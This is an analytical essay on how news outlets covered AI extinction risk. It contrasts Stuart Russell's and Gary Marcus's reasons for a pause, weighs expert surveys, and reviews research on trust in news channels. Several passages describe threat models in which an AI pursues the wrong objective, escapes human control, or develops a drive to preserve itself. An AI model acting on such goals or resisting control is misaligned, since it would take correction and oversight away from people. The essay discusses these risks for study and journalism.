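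Russell explained his position at length in an interview that CNN's opinion section published in May 2023. His central question was how people could keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than themselves. He said that facing a capable system with the wrong objective would be like humanity playing a chess match against it. Such objectives might arise unintentionally, because language models learn by imitating the writing of people who had purposes, and might end up with similar ones. He stressed that nobody knew whether this had happened.

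Russell proposed that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. An AI system would try to help people get the future they want, but start out uncertain about what that is. It would then have a reason to accept correction, because it could learn from it what people want. He admitted that this meant developing AI all over again, and mentioned estimates that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it.

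He did not think the chatbots of 2023 were about to take over. He had mostly doubted that language models would lead to real intelligence, and now saw them as one piece of a jigsaw puzzle that nobody knew how to complete. When chief executives asked where to use them, he suggested anywhere they currently employed "a psychotic 6 year old who lives in a fantasy world". He also discussed discrimination, automated blackmail and disinformation, and said that social media algorithms had probably done the most harm so far. A reporter could have used this interview to write a whole article about present harms without misquoting him.

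In comments to Agence France-Presse that June, as carried by the Taipei Times, Marcus said he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He was more worried that people were building AI systems without very good control over them.

Marcus's talk of "control" sounds like Russell's, but his examples were different. In one, fake pictures and videos that are cheap to make could help the best liars win elections. In the other, someone could use AI to manipulate the markets, Americans could wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel could end in nuclear war. The AI has no aims of its own in either example. Marcus uses "control" to cover both unreliable machines and the people who exploit them. Russell is concerned with a machine that pursues the wrong goal very effectively.

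Someone who read only the headline could easily miss the difference. Marcus's April 2023 TED talk was titled *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, which suggests an AI that has escaped its makers, but the organisers' summary is about untrustworthy technology, misinformation and democracy.

Marcus and Russell differed more clearly in what they signed. Marcus signed the pause letter but not the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. He thought it fair to ask why the statement's signatories were building AI at all if they believed in the risk. Russell told CNN that he had not been involved in writing the pause letter. He understood its underlying concern to be that regulation should be in place before uncontrollable general-purpose AI arrived. The two men had similar views on regulation. Russell wanted agencies like those for aviation and nuclear power, with some coordination across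 countries, and Marcus had asked the US Senate for a national or international agency.

Both men also had a professional interest in their diagnoses being accepted. Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to make AI systems beneficial, and the remedy he described to CNN is the kind of work he does. Marcus has long criticised the methods behind current AI, and has expressed interest in working on alignment himself, given the right funding. These interests are a reason to examine their arguments and not rely only on their titles, though they don't make either man wrong.

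### Their positions since 2023

In a 2023 Time profile by Will Henshall, Russell thought it increasingly likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. But he was more optimistic on balance than ten years earlier, because the pause letter and similar warnings had made governments willing to listen. By June 2026 he sounded more alarmed. *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), a German news report, describes his warning that humanity is losing control of the technology. He had the same concern in 2023, but now he described the loss as already under way.

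Marcus changed his estimate for a reason mostly unrelated to Russell's argument. In a May 2025 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he considered extinction vanishingly unlikely because people are genetically diverse, live all over the planet and are very resourceful. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction.

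Marcus changed his view because of Elon Musk. Musk's company xAI had released a chatbot that produced antisemitic and violent material, and Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Musk also hoped to build billions of robots. Marcus now found it conceivable that a powerful, reckless person could spread a poorly controlled AI around the world, though he still thought it unlikely that an AI would itself be malicious any time soon.

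In his September 2026 reply to Coxon, Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't believe that they are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. He also wants someone to explain how they would kill every last person, even if they had both the intelligence and the motive. He says he has never seen anyone who makes the extinction argument explain this with sophistication.

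This is a good objection to the claim that AI will kill everyone, because people may lose control of a system and suffer terribly for it without dying out. It is weaker against the claim that extinction is possible, which Marcus accepts by putting the chance at 3 percent.

He also blamed a decade of warnings for making AI companies richer, since investors seemed to put in billions more after each one. One of his examples of the "Doomers'" talent for publicity was the pause letter, which he had signed.

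### What "professor wants a pause" leaves out

In spring 2023, the professors in the CNN and CNBC clips both called for a pause in AI, but for different reasons. The titles of both clips come close to "Professor calls for a pause in AI", which gives the expert's authority and recommendation but no evidence. A viewer who saw both clips with the sound off might conclude that two experts had independently confirmed the same danger.

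Marcus and Russell had different reasons for a pause, so a technical advance could weaken one case without weakening the other. If developers produced a chatbot that never invented facts and reliably refused to write propaganda, much of Marcus's case would be gone. Russell's would remain and might even be stronger, because companies would trust a reliable system with more important work, where a wrong objective could do more damage. If engineers proved that a system would always defer to its owner, that would largely answer Russell's question about control, but the owner might use it to spread propaganda. Russell raised this problem himself when he asked CNN's readers what would stop "Dr. Evil" once people knew how to build perfectly safe AI.

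Viewers who don't hear the reasons will also misunderstand later news. Someone who assumed in 2023 that Marcus wanted a pause to prevent extinction would probably think he had changed his mind by 2026, though he had been making much the same objection to extinction scenarios since at least June 2023.

The word "professor" also doesn't show that Russell and Marcus have different backgrounds, each relevant to different claims. Russell is a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber.

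### Do a few people supply the whole story?

Critics often say the extinction story comes from a small network. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story imposed by the AI industry. Horváthová found people or institutions connected with effective altruism in all five articles she studied, none of which mentioned the movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give priority to preventing human extinction. A research team at University College London (UCL) complained more broadly that researchers' wide range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

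Many people treated Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the usual reply that some of the most influential people in AI had been issuing similar warnings for years. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

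The reply shows that the warning is not confined to a fringe, but it only partly answers Ball's criticism. Musk and Amodei both run AI companies, so they are the people Ball has in mind. Hinton is a better example because he left Google before he began warning the public. Amodei's figure also covers more than extinction, since things could go really badly and still leave most people alive.

None of the three numbers comes with a calculation. Axios' companion piece, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), quotes the objection that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". Hinton's gut feeling deserves more attention than a layperson's, but his percentage adds little to simply saying that he is seriously worried.

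The network criticism contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that few people get to make the extinction argument in the news, and the other is that few experts believe it. Journalists could keep quoting the same ten people about a view that thousands of researchers share. A list of famous names can't show how widely researchers share it, so a survey is better evidence.

### How researchers are divided

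Three surveys asked quite different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which a UCL team ran. The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a later round of the survey that Time and The Economist cited that spring.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this question | Probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
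| O'Donovan and colleagues, answers from summer 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing about AI that most worries them, in their own words | About 3% named existential risk, by a second-hand account |
| Field, published in 2025 | 111 experts, mostly academics | Agreement with nine statements | 77%: technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43%: those risks are generally overstated |

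The 3 percent figure comes from Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That headline claims too much, because the survey question asked only for researchers' biggest worry. The survey team made nearly as strong a claim in their own essay for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where they answered that their survey suggested not. A researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts and UCL results can therefore both be accurate.

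The AI Impacts question has the opposite weakness, because respondents give a number for something they may never have considered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions were asked from the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk.

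In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the fourth, so the exact wording made little difference. But all four versions still raised extinction or something like it, which was Dietterich's complaint. About one in seven of those invited answered, and if other sceptics refused as he did, the results overstate the profession's concern.

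Half the respondents gave 5 percent or less, while a minority gave figures high enough to pull the mean above 16 percent. People with a strong interest in the subject can differ greatly from the typical researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of 50.5 percent to almost the same question before the discussion began. The audience had chosen to come, and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

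In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the estimates and found two clusters of experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, and they tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups disagree about the premises of the extinction argument that concern AI's aims and human control.

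Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts, and concluded that advocates should start by explaining the basics. That may be right, but the correlation would also appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read the literature. Field writes in his summary that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. But in his table, 63 percent had no real familiarity with it, which leaves 37 percent who knew at least a little.

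Only a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship programme, so his percentages are rough. All three sets of answers also date from early 2025 or earlier, before the rapid progress and the incidents that prompted the warnings of September 2026. Opinion may have shifted a good deal since then, in a direction we can't infer from these surveys.

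### When to pair a worried expert with a sceptic

Suppose a programme invites Roman Yampolskiy, who according to Field puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Both are experts with serious arguments, and the pairing accurately shows how far apart experts can be. But a viewer who averages their estimates would get about 50 percent, ten times the median in the 2023 survey, and so get the wrong idea of where most experts stand.

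Marcus's estimate of "maybe 3%" in July 2025 is not far below the researchers' median of 5 percent, which also covered permanent disempowerment short of extinction. If a programme chose him as the sceptic opposite Coxon, as would seem natural, he would look as if he denied the danger, though his estimate is close to the typical one. The two would still have plenty to argue about, and viewers could learn from the debate, as long as the host did not present them as representing the two halves of the profession.

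Whether a pairing of guests is fair also depends on the question they debate. In Field's survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and the average answer was close to neutral, so two guests on opposite sides of that question would represent opinion reasonably well. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and the average answer in every professional group leaned toward agreement. If the same two guests debated whether anyone should worry at all, they would make a minority position look as if half the field held it.

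Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of Field's respondents must have agreed with both statements, that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them anyway. These views are compatible, but a debate between a believer and a doubter leaves out experts who hold both.

Field compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science, which he blames for delays in policy. His results do not support using that comparison to argue that reporters should stop giving sceptics equal time on every question. Climate scientists agree on the basic facts of warming and its cause, whereas the AI experts he surveyed were divided on whether future systems would have goals of their own, with 37 percent agreeing that they would be mere tools. An even split misrepresents expert opinion on whether to worry about AI, but leaving out the sceptics would misrepresent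 opinion on whether AI will have its own goals just as badly.

Pairing two guests is most useful when both address the same step of the argument and give reasons. Marcus demanded to know how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, a question specific enough that someone who shares Coxon's view could try to answer it. Russell and Marcus together could have explained what a pause was for and what would have to happen before it ended. If one guest predicts extinction and the other replies that disinformation is the real problem, both may be right, and the audience hasn't heard them disagree about extinction.

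A host with only one guest can still ask who in the field disagrees and why. On CNN, Michael Smerconish put two objections to Russell, both about what to do about the danger, but did not ask whether other researchers doubted that it existed.

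## What trust in a news channel is, and whether it changes the effect of the same words

Channel trust is how far a person believes what a news outlet reports, and it is separate from trust in the speaker. Someone who watched Professor Stuart Russell on CNN in April 2023 might have respected his knowledge of AI but suspected CNN of booking alarming guests, or believed CNN in general but found Russell far-fetched. Two people can watch the same broadcast and differ sharply in how much they trust the channel.

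### Familiarity, use and trust

People can know of an outlet without trusting it. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey from March 2025, which asked 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. Respondents marked the sources they had heard of, then which of those they generally trusted, and then which of the rest they distrusted. CNN was known to 95 percent of Democrats and 94 percent of Republicans (counting independents who lean towards a party). But 58 percent of Democrats trusted it and 14 percent distrusted it, while 21 percent of Republicans trusted it and 58 percent distrusted it.

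Asking about distrust separately from trust matters most for lesser-known sources. Only 14 percent of Republicans trusted the Tucker Carlson Network, fewer than trusted CNN, but most Republicans had never heard of it and just 6 percent distrusted it. Ranking the two by trust alone would put it below CNN among Republicans, even though far more of them distrusted CNN.

Using a news channel is also different from trusting it. About 18 percent of Democrats regularly got news from Fox News, which 64 percent of Democrats distrusted, and 20 percent of Republicans regularly got news from CNN. Those viewers may come mainly from the minority who trust the channel, but people also watch channels they distrust, either to hear what the other side is hearing or because someone else chose the channel. Surveys also define use differently. Pew asked about regular use, YouGov asks about the past month, and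 the Reuters Institute at Oxford asks about the past week.

Trust in the news generally is a poor guide to trust in one channel. In YouGov's *Trust in Media* (2025), 32 percent of Americans rated the news in general as trustworthy, but 52 percent said so of the news they regularly consumed. People who tell a pollster that they distrust the media may well be thinking of channels they don't watch. Barrett Media's *NBC News, ABC News Most Trusted U.S. TV News Brands* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, in which 25 percent of Americans trusted the news overall, while 40 percent trusted CNN and 33 percent trusted Fox News.

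### How Democrats and Republicans rate the five outlets

Pew's list included CNN and Fox News but not CNBC, The Economist or Time. YouGov's May 2025 survey of 2,211 adult citizens covered all five. YouGov reports net trust, the percentage who call an outlet's news trustworthy or very trustworthy minus the percentage who call it untrustworthy or very untrustworthy.

| Outlet | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Everyone | Answered "don't know" |
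|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | +57 | −5 | −23 | +8 | 10% |
| CNBC | +44 | −3 | −19 | +6 | 20% |
| The Economist | +33 | +5 | +1 | +12 | 37% |
| Time | +47 | +4 | −3 | +15 | 19% |
| Fox News | −30 | −14 | +46 | 0 | 7% |

Fox News's overall score of zero describes hardly anyone. YouGov weighted its sample to about 31 percent Democrats and 32 percent Republicans, which leaves 37 percent for everyone else. The national figure is roughly the average of the three groups in those proportions:

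> 0.31 × (−30) + 0.37 × (−14) + 0.32 × 46 ≈ 0

Fox's net trust score was zero because 35 percent of Americans trusted its news and 35 percent distrusted it. An outlet would get the same score if every respondent called it neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. A researcher who used the national average to predict how people would respond to a Fox label would therefore expect no effect, even though the label might strongly attract one party and repel the other.

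CNN and The Economist have similar national averages, of +8 and +12, but the parties are 80 points apart on CNN and 32 points apart on The Economist. Much of that difference comes from people who have no opinion of The Economist. Among Republicans, 40 percent didn't know how trustworthy it was, compared with 6 percent for CNN. Many viewers may therefore learn almost nothing from seeing The Economist's name on a video about AI, whereas nearly everyone has a view of CNN.

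The split has since widened. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), based on a survey that May, found Democrats and Republicans 85 points apart on both CNN and Fox News. Fox's national score had fallen to −10 and its score among Democrats had dropped 15 points, while CNN had lost between 11 and 14 points among Republicans. The business outlets' national scores changed less. *WSJ, Reuters and FT see increase in trust* (Roush, 2026) reports that The Economist went from 12 to 11 and CNBC from 6 to 3. YouGov still counted The Economist among the few outlets that more people in each party trusted than distrusted.

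The percentages depend on the question. YouGov found that 29 percent of Republicans considered CNN's news trustworthy in 2025, compared with Pew's 21 percent. Pew recruited its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and asked people to pick out sources they trusted, while YouGov surveyed volunteers from its own panel and used a five-point scale. Both surveys show the same large divide. They were conducted about two years after the AI news items of spring 2023, so they can't stand in for what viewers of those items said about trust at the time.

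### Where trust could make a difference

Trust can affect who sees a message in the first place. According to Pew, 57 percent of Republicans regularly got news from Fox and 20 percent from CNN. If the same fraction of each network's regular viewers saw a clip, it would reach nearly three times as many Republicans on Fox as on CNN, even if the network's name had no influence on the people watching. Channel use also depends on habit and on what else is on, so trust can explain only part of the difference in reach.

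Psychologists distinguish receiving a message from yielding to it. Chaiken (1980) describes reception as attention and comprehension, which here means following what Russell said about a machine fetching coffee. Yielding is coming to agree with him. One Republican who distrusts CNN might stop listening and miss the example, while another might understand it but assume that CNN had left out the other side. A researcher who asks only whether viewers agree can't distinguish these two reactions. Distrust might also increase attention, if the viewer listens closely for mistakes.

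Viewers may also draw conclusions from an outlet's decision to say something at all. Baum and his colleague Tim Groeling studied this in *Shot by the Messenger*, using an experiment with news stories labelled CNN or Fox News and a national survey about the Iraq War. They expected criticism of a Republican president by other Republicans to hurt him most, especially on a conservative outlet, because it went against the critics' own interests, and they expected praise from Democrats to help him most, especially on a liberal outlet. They found that statements made against the speaker's own interests moved opinion more than predictable ones, and that an outlet people regard as hostile can make certain messages more credible.

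Distrust can therefore help a message as well as hurt it, depending on what people expect the outlet to say. This is harder to apply to AI because in 2023 neither party was known for a position on AI extinction, so many viewers probably didn't expect either network to take a particular side. Only ordinary trust or distrust of the network would affect how those viewers received the message. But a viewer who thinks of Fox News as friendly to business might find a demand to shut down AI companies more convincing there than on CNN.

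### The same articles under trusted and distrusted names

To isolate the effect of a source, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them. Hovland and Weiss (1951) did this in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on topics then in dispute, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. The same article ended with a name the students trusted in some booklets and one they distrusted in others. The submarine article came from either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 percent had.

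Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of each article, which used essentially the same facts to reach opposite conclusions, so that either source could plausibly have written either version. They asked the students for their opinions five days before the reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then immediately after it and again four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions. Each read two articles attributed to trusted sources and two attributed to distrusted ones, which gave 122 readings of each kind.

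The researchers counted how often students moved towards an article's position after reading it and subtracted how often they moved away. Immediately after reading, the net shift was 23.0 percent for trusted sources and 6.6 percent for distrusted ones. The figures were similar, at 22.5 and 8.4 percent, when the researchers sorted the readings by each student's own rating of the source.

The source made no such difference to what the students learned. They answered 84.0 percent of the factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5 percent after reading a distrusted one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In Chaiken's terms, the source's name affected yielding but not reception. However, the name had little opportunity to affect reception because a lecturer had asked the students to read every article carefully, whereas someone at home who dislikes CNN can change the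 channel.

After four weeks, the trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Their net shift had fallen from 23.0 to 12.3 percent, while the shift for distrusted sources had grown from 6.6 to 14.0 percent. Hovland and Weiss called this growth a sleeper effect. They suggested that all students forgot some of what they had read, but that those who had read a distrusted source also gradually stopped connecting the argument with its source, and so lost their reason for rejecting it. A survey taken right after people watch a clip may therefore measure the outlet's influence when it is strongest.

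They did not expect this to happen with every source. If people always think of a person and a position together, the person's name should keep its effect. A reader who already knew Eliezer Yudkowsky for his predictions of extinction would probably remember a month later that the argument was his, but might well forget that it had appeared in Time.

One reason not to apply the 16-point gap to CNN and Fox News is that it varied greatly by topic. On submarines, the net shift was 36.0 percent with Oppenheimer's name and zero with Pravda's. On the future of cinemas, however, it was slightly larger for a film-gossip columnist (16.7 percent) than for Fortune magazine (12.9 percent). Some of this variation is surely chance, since each group had about 30 readings, but an experiment on AI alone could still give a quite different answer from one on taxes or war.

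The students also agreed about who was trustworthy. Almost none of them believed Pravda, whereas an American audience would be divided over CNN. The names included both people and publications, so the experiment doesn't separate trust in a speaker from trust in an outlet. If Russell made the same argument on Fox instead of CNN, only the outlet would change. That should have a smaller effect than replacing Oppenheimer with Pravda, which changes the author, if viewers mainly judge an argument by who makes it.

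Prior opinion mattered about as much as the source. The students said the article's facts justified its conclusion in the following percentages of cases.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Student already agreed | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| Student disagreed or didn't know | 50.0% | 36.7% |

A distrusted source that told students what they already believed did about as well as a trusted source that told them something else. If Democrats and Republicans already hold different views on AI, a researcher comparing their reactions to a CNN clip could easily mistake the effect of those views for the effect of trust in CNN.

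### Labels on news from CNN and Fox

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman (2001) asked whether a frame needs a credible source to work. In one experiment, people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. The article stressed either free speech or public safety, and was labeled as coming from either The New York Times or the National Enquirer. The frame changed the opinions of people who thought they were reading the Times, but not of those who thought they were reading the Enquirer. Druckman concluded that framing succeeds only if the source is credible.

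His two publications differ in reputation much more than most of the outlets that covered AI risk. In 2025 YouGov gave the National Enquirer a net score of −37, the lowest of any news outlet in the survey. A frame may well fail when it comes from a source that most people consider worthless, but that is little evidence of whether the same frame would work better under CNBC's name or Time's.

Joel Turner's 2007 experiment is closer to the case of AI news because it used CNN and Fox News. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Turner took five television stories and told some students that the stories had aired on CNN, others that they had aired on Fox, and a control group nothing about their origin. A local news presenter recorded the stories and worked the network's name and slogan into the broadcast. Students saw the stories as more liberal with the CNN label than with no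 label, and as more conservative with the Fox label. The labels had the most effect on students whose politics were opposed to the network's supposed leaning.

The control group improves on the Yale design, in which a gap between two sources could mean that the trusted name helped, that the distrusted name hurt, or both. Turner's results show that each network's name changed how biased the story seemed to viewers, but he didn't measure whether they believed it. A conservative student might have thought a CNN story about a suicide bombing was slanted and still accepted that the bombing took place. Perceived bias could lead to disbelief, but an experiment would have to measure both to show that it did.

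More recent work on headlines found little effect of this kind. *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2020) reports survey experiments with nearly 7,000 Americans. Making the publisher's name more visible did not significantly change how accurate people thought the headlines were. One reason was that distrusted publishers tended to run headlines that people already found implausible, so seeing the publisher's name added little.

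This need not contradict Hovland and Weiss, who attributed the same text to Oppenheimer and to Pravda. They tested the effect a name can have when nothing else differs, whereas the headline experiments measure how much it adds to real news, where more trusted outlets usually publish more plausible headlines. The claim that AI will kill everyone is a partial exception, because many people find it implausible but respected outlets have carried it. The name may matter more for that claim than for an ordinary headline, though this would need to be tested with AI news.

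### Fox viewers who watched CNN

In all these experiments, the researchers showed people the material for a few minutes. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla instead changed what people watched at home for a month. In September 2020 they paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they were watching. The other Fox viewers in the study kept watching what they usually watched.

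The viewers who switched learned things that CNN had covered and Fox had not, including facts about the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of their political attitudes changed. They also became less confident that Fox would report bad news about President Trump. Most of these changes had faded about two months later, after the payments stopped and the viewers went back to Fox.

Distrust of CNN evidently did not stop the viewers from learning from it. But Broockman and Kalla did not measure the effect of the CNN label. Their two groups saw different stories, different amounts of coverage and different logos, so we cannot tell from the results whether the viewers would have learned even more from identical reports on Fox. The results also fit the idea that distrust works largely by keeping people away, since these viewers had to be paid to watch CNN and did not keep watching. A month of daily coverage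 is also far more than one clip about AI, and the viewers' opinions about the pandemic in an election year were probably more settled than most people's opinions about AI.

People may also learn more in an experiment than they would from the news. *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments* compared how much people learned about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, from a survey experiment and from actual news coverage. Outside the experiment, the only people who learned as much as its participants were those who came across the facts in the news source they had chosen and those who had been unsure of the facts to begin with. This suggests that an experiment might fairly estimate how a CNN clip about AI risk affects CNN's own audience and people with no firm view, but would exaggerate its effect on the public as a whole.

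### One clip, two labels

An experiment on channel trust and AI risk could follow Turner's design but ask what viewers believe. Researchers could take a two-minute clip of Russell speaking, with no presenter in view, and add either a CNN logo or a Fox News logo. Within each party, they would randomly assign viewers to one of the two versions. Viewers would then rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they agree that AI could cause human extinction. The average ratings below are invented.

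| | CNN label | Fox News label |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 40 |
| Republicans | 36 | 44 |

The label effect in each party is the average under the CNN label minus the average under the Fox label:

> Democrats: 46 − 40 = +6
>
> Republicans: 36 − 44 = −8

The two effects average −1, close to zero, because the parties respond in opposite directions. Fox's national trust score likewise averages over opposite responses. The difference between the effects, 6 − (−8) = 14 points, measures how much the label effect depends on party. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If Republicans had instead averaged 38 under the CNN label and 32 under the Fox label, the label effect would be +6 in both parties and the interaction would be zero. CNN's name would then be more persuasive than Fox's to both parties, on average, despite their opposite opinions of the two networks.

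The four averages can't show whether the clip itself persuaded anybody without a comparison group that watched nothing about AI. Suppose Republicans in that group averaged 34. Russell would then have raised Republicans' ratings by 10 points on Fox and by 2 points on CNN. Distrust of CNN would have removed most of his effect on them, but would not have turned them against his argument. Another group who saw the clip without a logo would show whether the CNN logo lowered Republicans' ratings, the Fox logo raised them, or both.

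Even a large interaction would not prove that trust was responsible. Party is only a rough substitute for trust, since in YouGov's 2025 figures 29 percent of Republicans considered CNN's news trustworthy and 26 percent of Democrats said the same of Fox's. The researchers should ask each person about both networks some days beforehand, as Hovland and Weiss did with their sources, and check whether the label effect follows those answers within each party. This would still be weaker evidence than the label effect itself, because trust cannot be assigned at random as logos can, and people who trust CNN may differ from other people in age, education or knowledge of AI.

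Not every item could carry both labels. Russell could plausibly have appeared on either network, but many viewers would recognise Peter Doocy as a Fox correspondent and wouldn't believe a CNN logo on his question at the White House. The Economist's explainer has a similar problem because a member of its own staff presents it. Changing the outlet for these items would mean recording a new version with another presenter, which would change the speaker as well as the outlet.

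The experiment would also have to be large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is typical for this kind of scale, the standard error of the interaction is 50/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in each of the four groups. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 5 points, and the researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 14 points. To have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 4 points, they would need about 1,225 people per group, or 4,900 in all.

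## What viewers believed after seeing the items

The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys are the most direct evidence of what people believed after seeing the seven items from spring 2023. The Observatory used them to argue that trusted channels are better at raising awareness of AI risk. But it surveyed only 50 people per item and showed each item as its outlet had published it, so the surveys are much weaker evidence for that claim than an experiment that changed only the outlet's name would be.

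### The first round, December 2022

The Observatory first tried its method on ten other items. Otto Barten (2023) reported the results in *Paper Summary*, which followed a longer paper by his colleague Alexia Georgiadis. The Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 for each item, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The items were three videos (featuring Elon Musk, the YouTube star PewDiePie and, on CNN, Stephen Hawking), four American articles and three Dutch articles.

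Each person surveyed answered some questions, read or watched one item, and then answered the same questions again. The surveys had no control group that answered twice without seeing an item about AI.

To measure awareness, the Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next century, with the most probable first. It counted a person's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. An invented participant who counts as a success would be:

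> Before: climate change, nuclear war, a pandemic.
>
> After: climate change, AI, nuclear war.

Awareness rose in 40 percent of participants on average, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. Ranking AI second both times would not count as an increase, nor would moving it from first to third. The Observatory also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the century, and the mean answer rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

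One reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that counting only the people whose estimates went up was misleading, because an item could also lower some people's estimates, and because a tiny rise counted as much as a huge one. Barten replied that the paper also compared mean estimates, which avoids both problems. Counting only rises is less of a problem for the awareness measure, because only about 7 percent of the Americans, or three or four people in a group of 50, named AI beforehand, so hardly anyone could have moved it down.

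A more serious problem is that people answered the second set of questions immediately after an item about AI ending humanity. Many probably guessed what the survey was about, and some may have added AI to please the researchers or because it was fresh in their minds. Given such a strong hint, it is surprising that on average 60 percent of participants did not add AI or move it up. They may have found the item unconvincing, or still thought three other dangers more likely. Some may not have been paying attention.

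In a later discussion, the Existential Risk Observatory noted that many people would just give an estimate for extinction, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. It still found that the two measures usually moved in the same direction.

In the first round, effects were also larger among women and people with a bachelor's degree. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise. The Observatory did not test how long the effects lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment at Yale, the advantage of trusted sources had disappeared after four weeks, so a gap between two outlets on the day of a survey might not last.

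### Seven items, seven groups

The second round, in April 2023, used the same design with 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. It also asked whether laboratories should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months, and how likely people were to vote in a referendum on such a pause. Where the Observatory reported an item's rank but not its figure, the table gives the range that the rank allows.

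| Item | Participants whose awareness rose | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern | Said yes to a pause, afterwards | Rise in mean likelihood of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, explainer | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 | under 54% | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| CNN, Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 | 54% | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 | 54% | 1.2 |
| Time, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 | under 54% | 1.5 |
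| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy | 30 to 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 | under 54% | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Fox News, article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 | under 54% | 0.1 |
| Fox News, White House clip | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 | under 54% | 0.3 |

Every group became more worried on average. Across the groups, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, the share saying yes to a pause by the laboratories rose from 24 to 39 percent, and the share saying yes or maybe rose from 61 to 73 percent. The share who wanted the American government to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly rose from 22 to 35 percent. Support for a government moratorium was highest after the CNBC interview, at 52 percent, and the CNN interview, at 44 percent.

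CNN and CNBC both interviewed a professor who wanted a pause. Hinton did not ask for one in the Fox article, and Peter Doocy only relayed someone else's demand in the White House clip. In one of the two Fox groups, the share saying yes fell. People may have adopted the recommendation they had just heard, whatever they thought of the channel. But the 54 percent figures show support after viewing, not how much it changed, and the CNN and CNBC groups may have been more in favor of a pause before viewing.

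The voting question measured how likely people were to vote, from 0 (definitely not voting) to 10 (certain to vote). Because a committed opponent of the pause could also answer 10, a rise on this scale shows that people cared more about the outcome but is little evidence of which side they would take.

### The argument from trust

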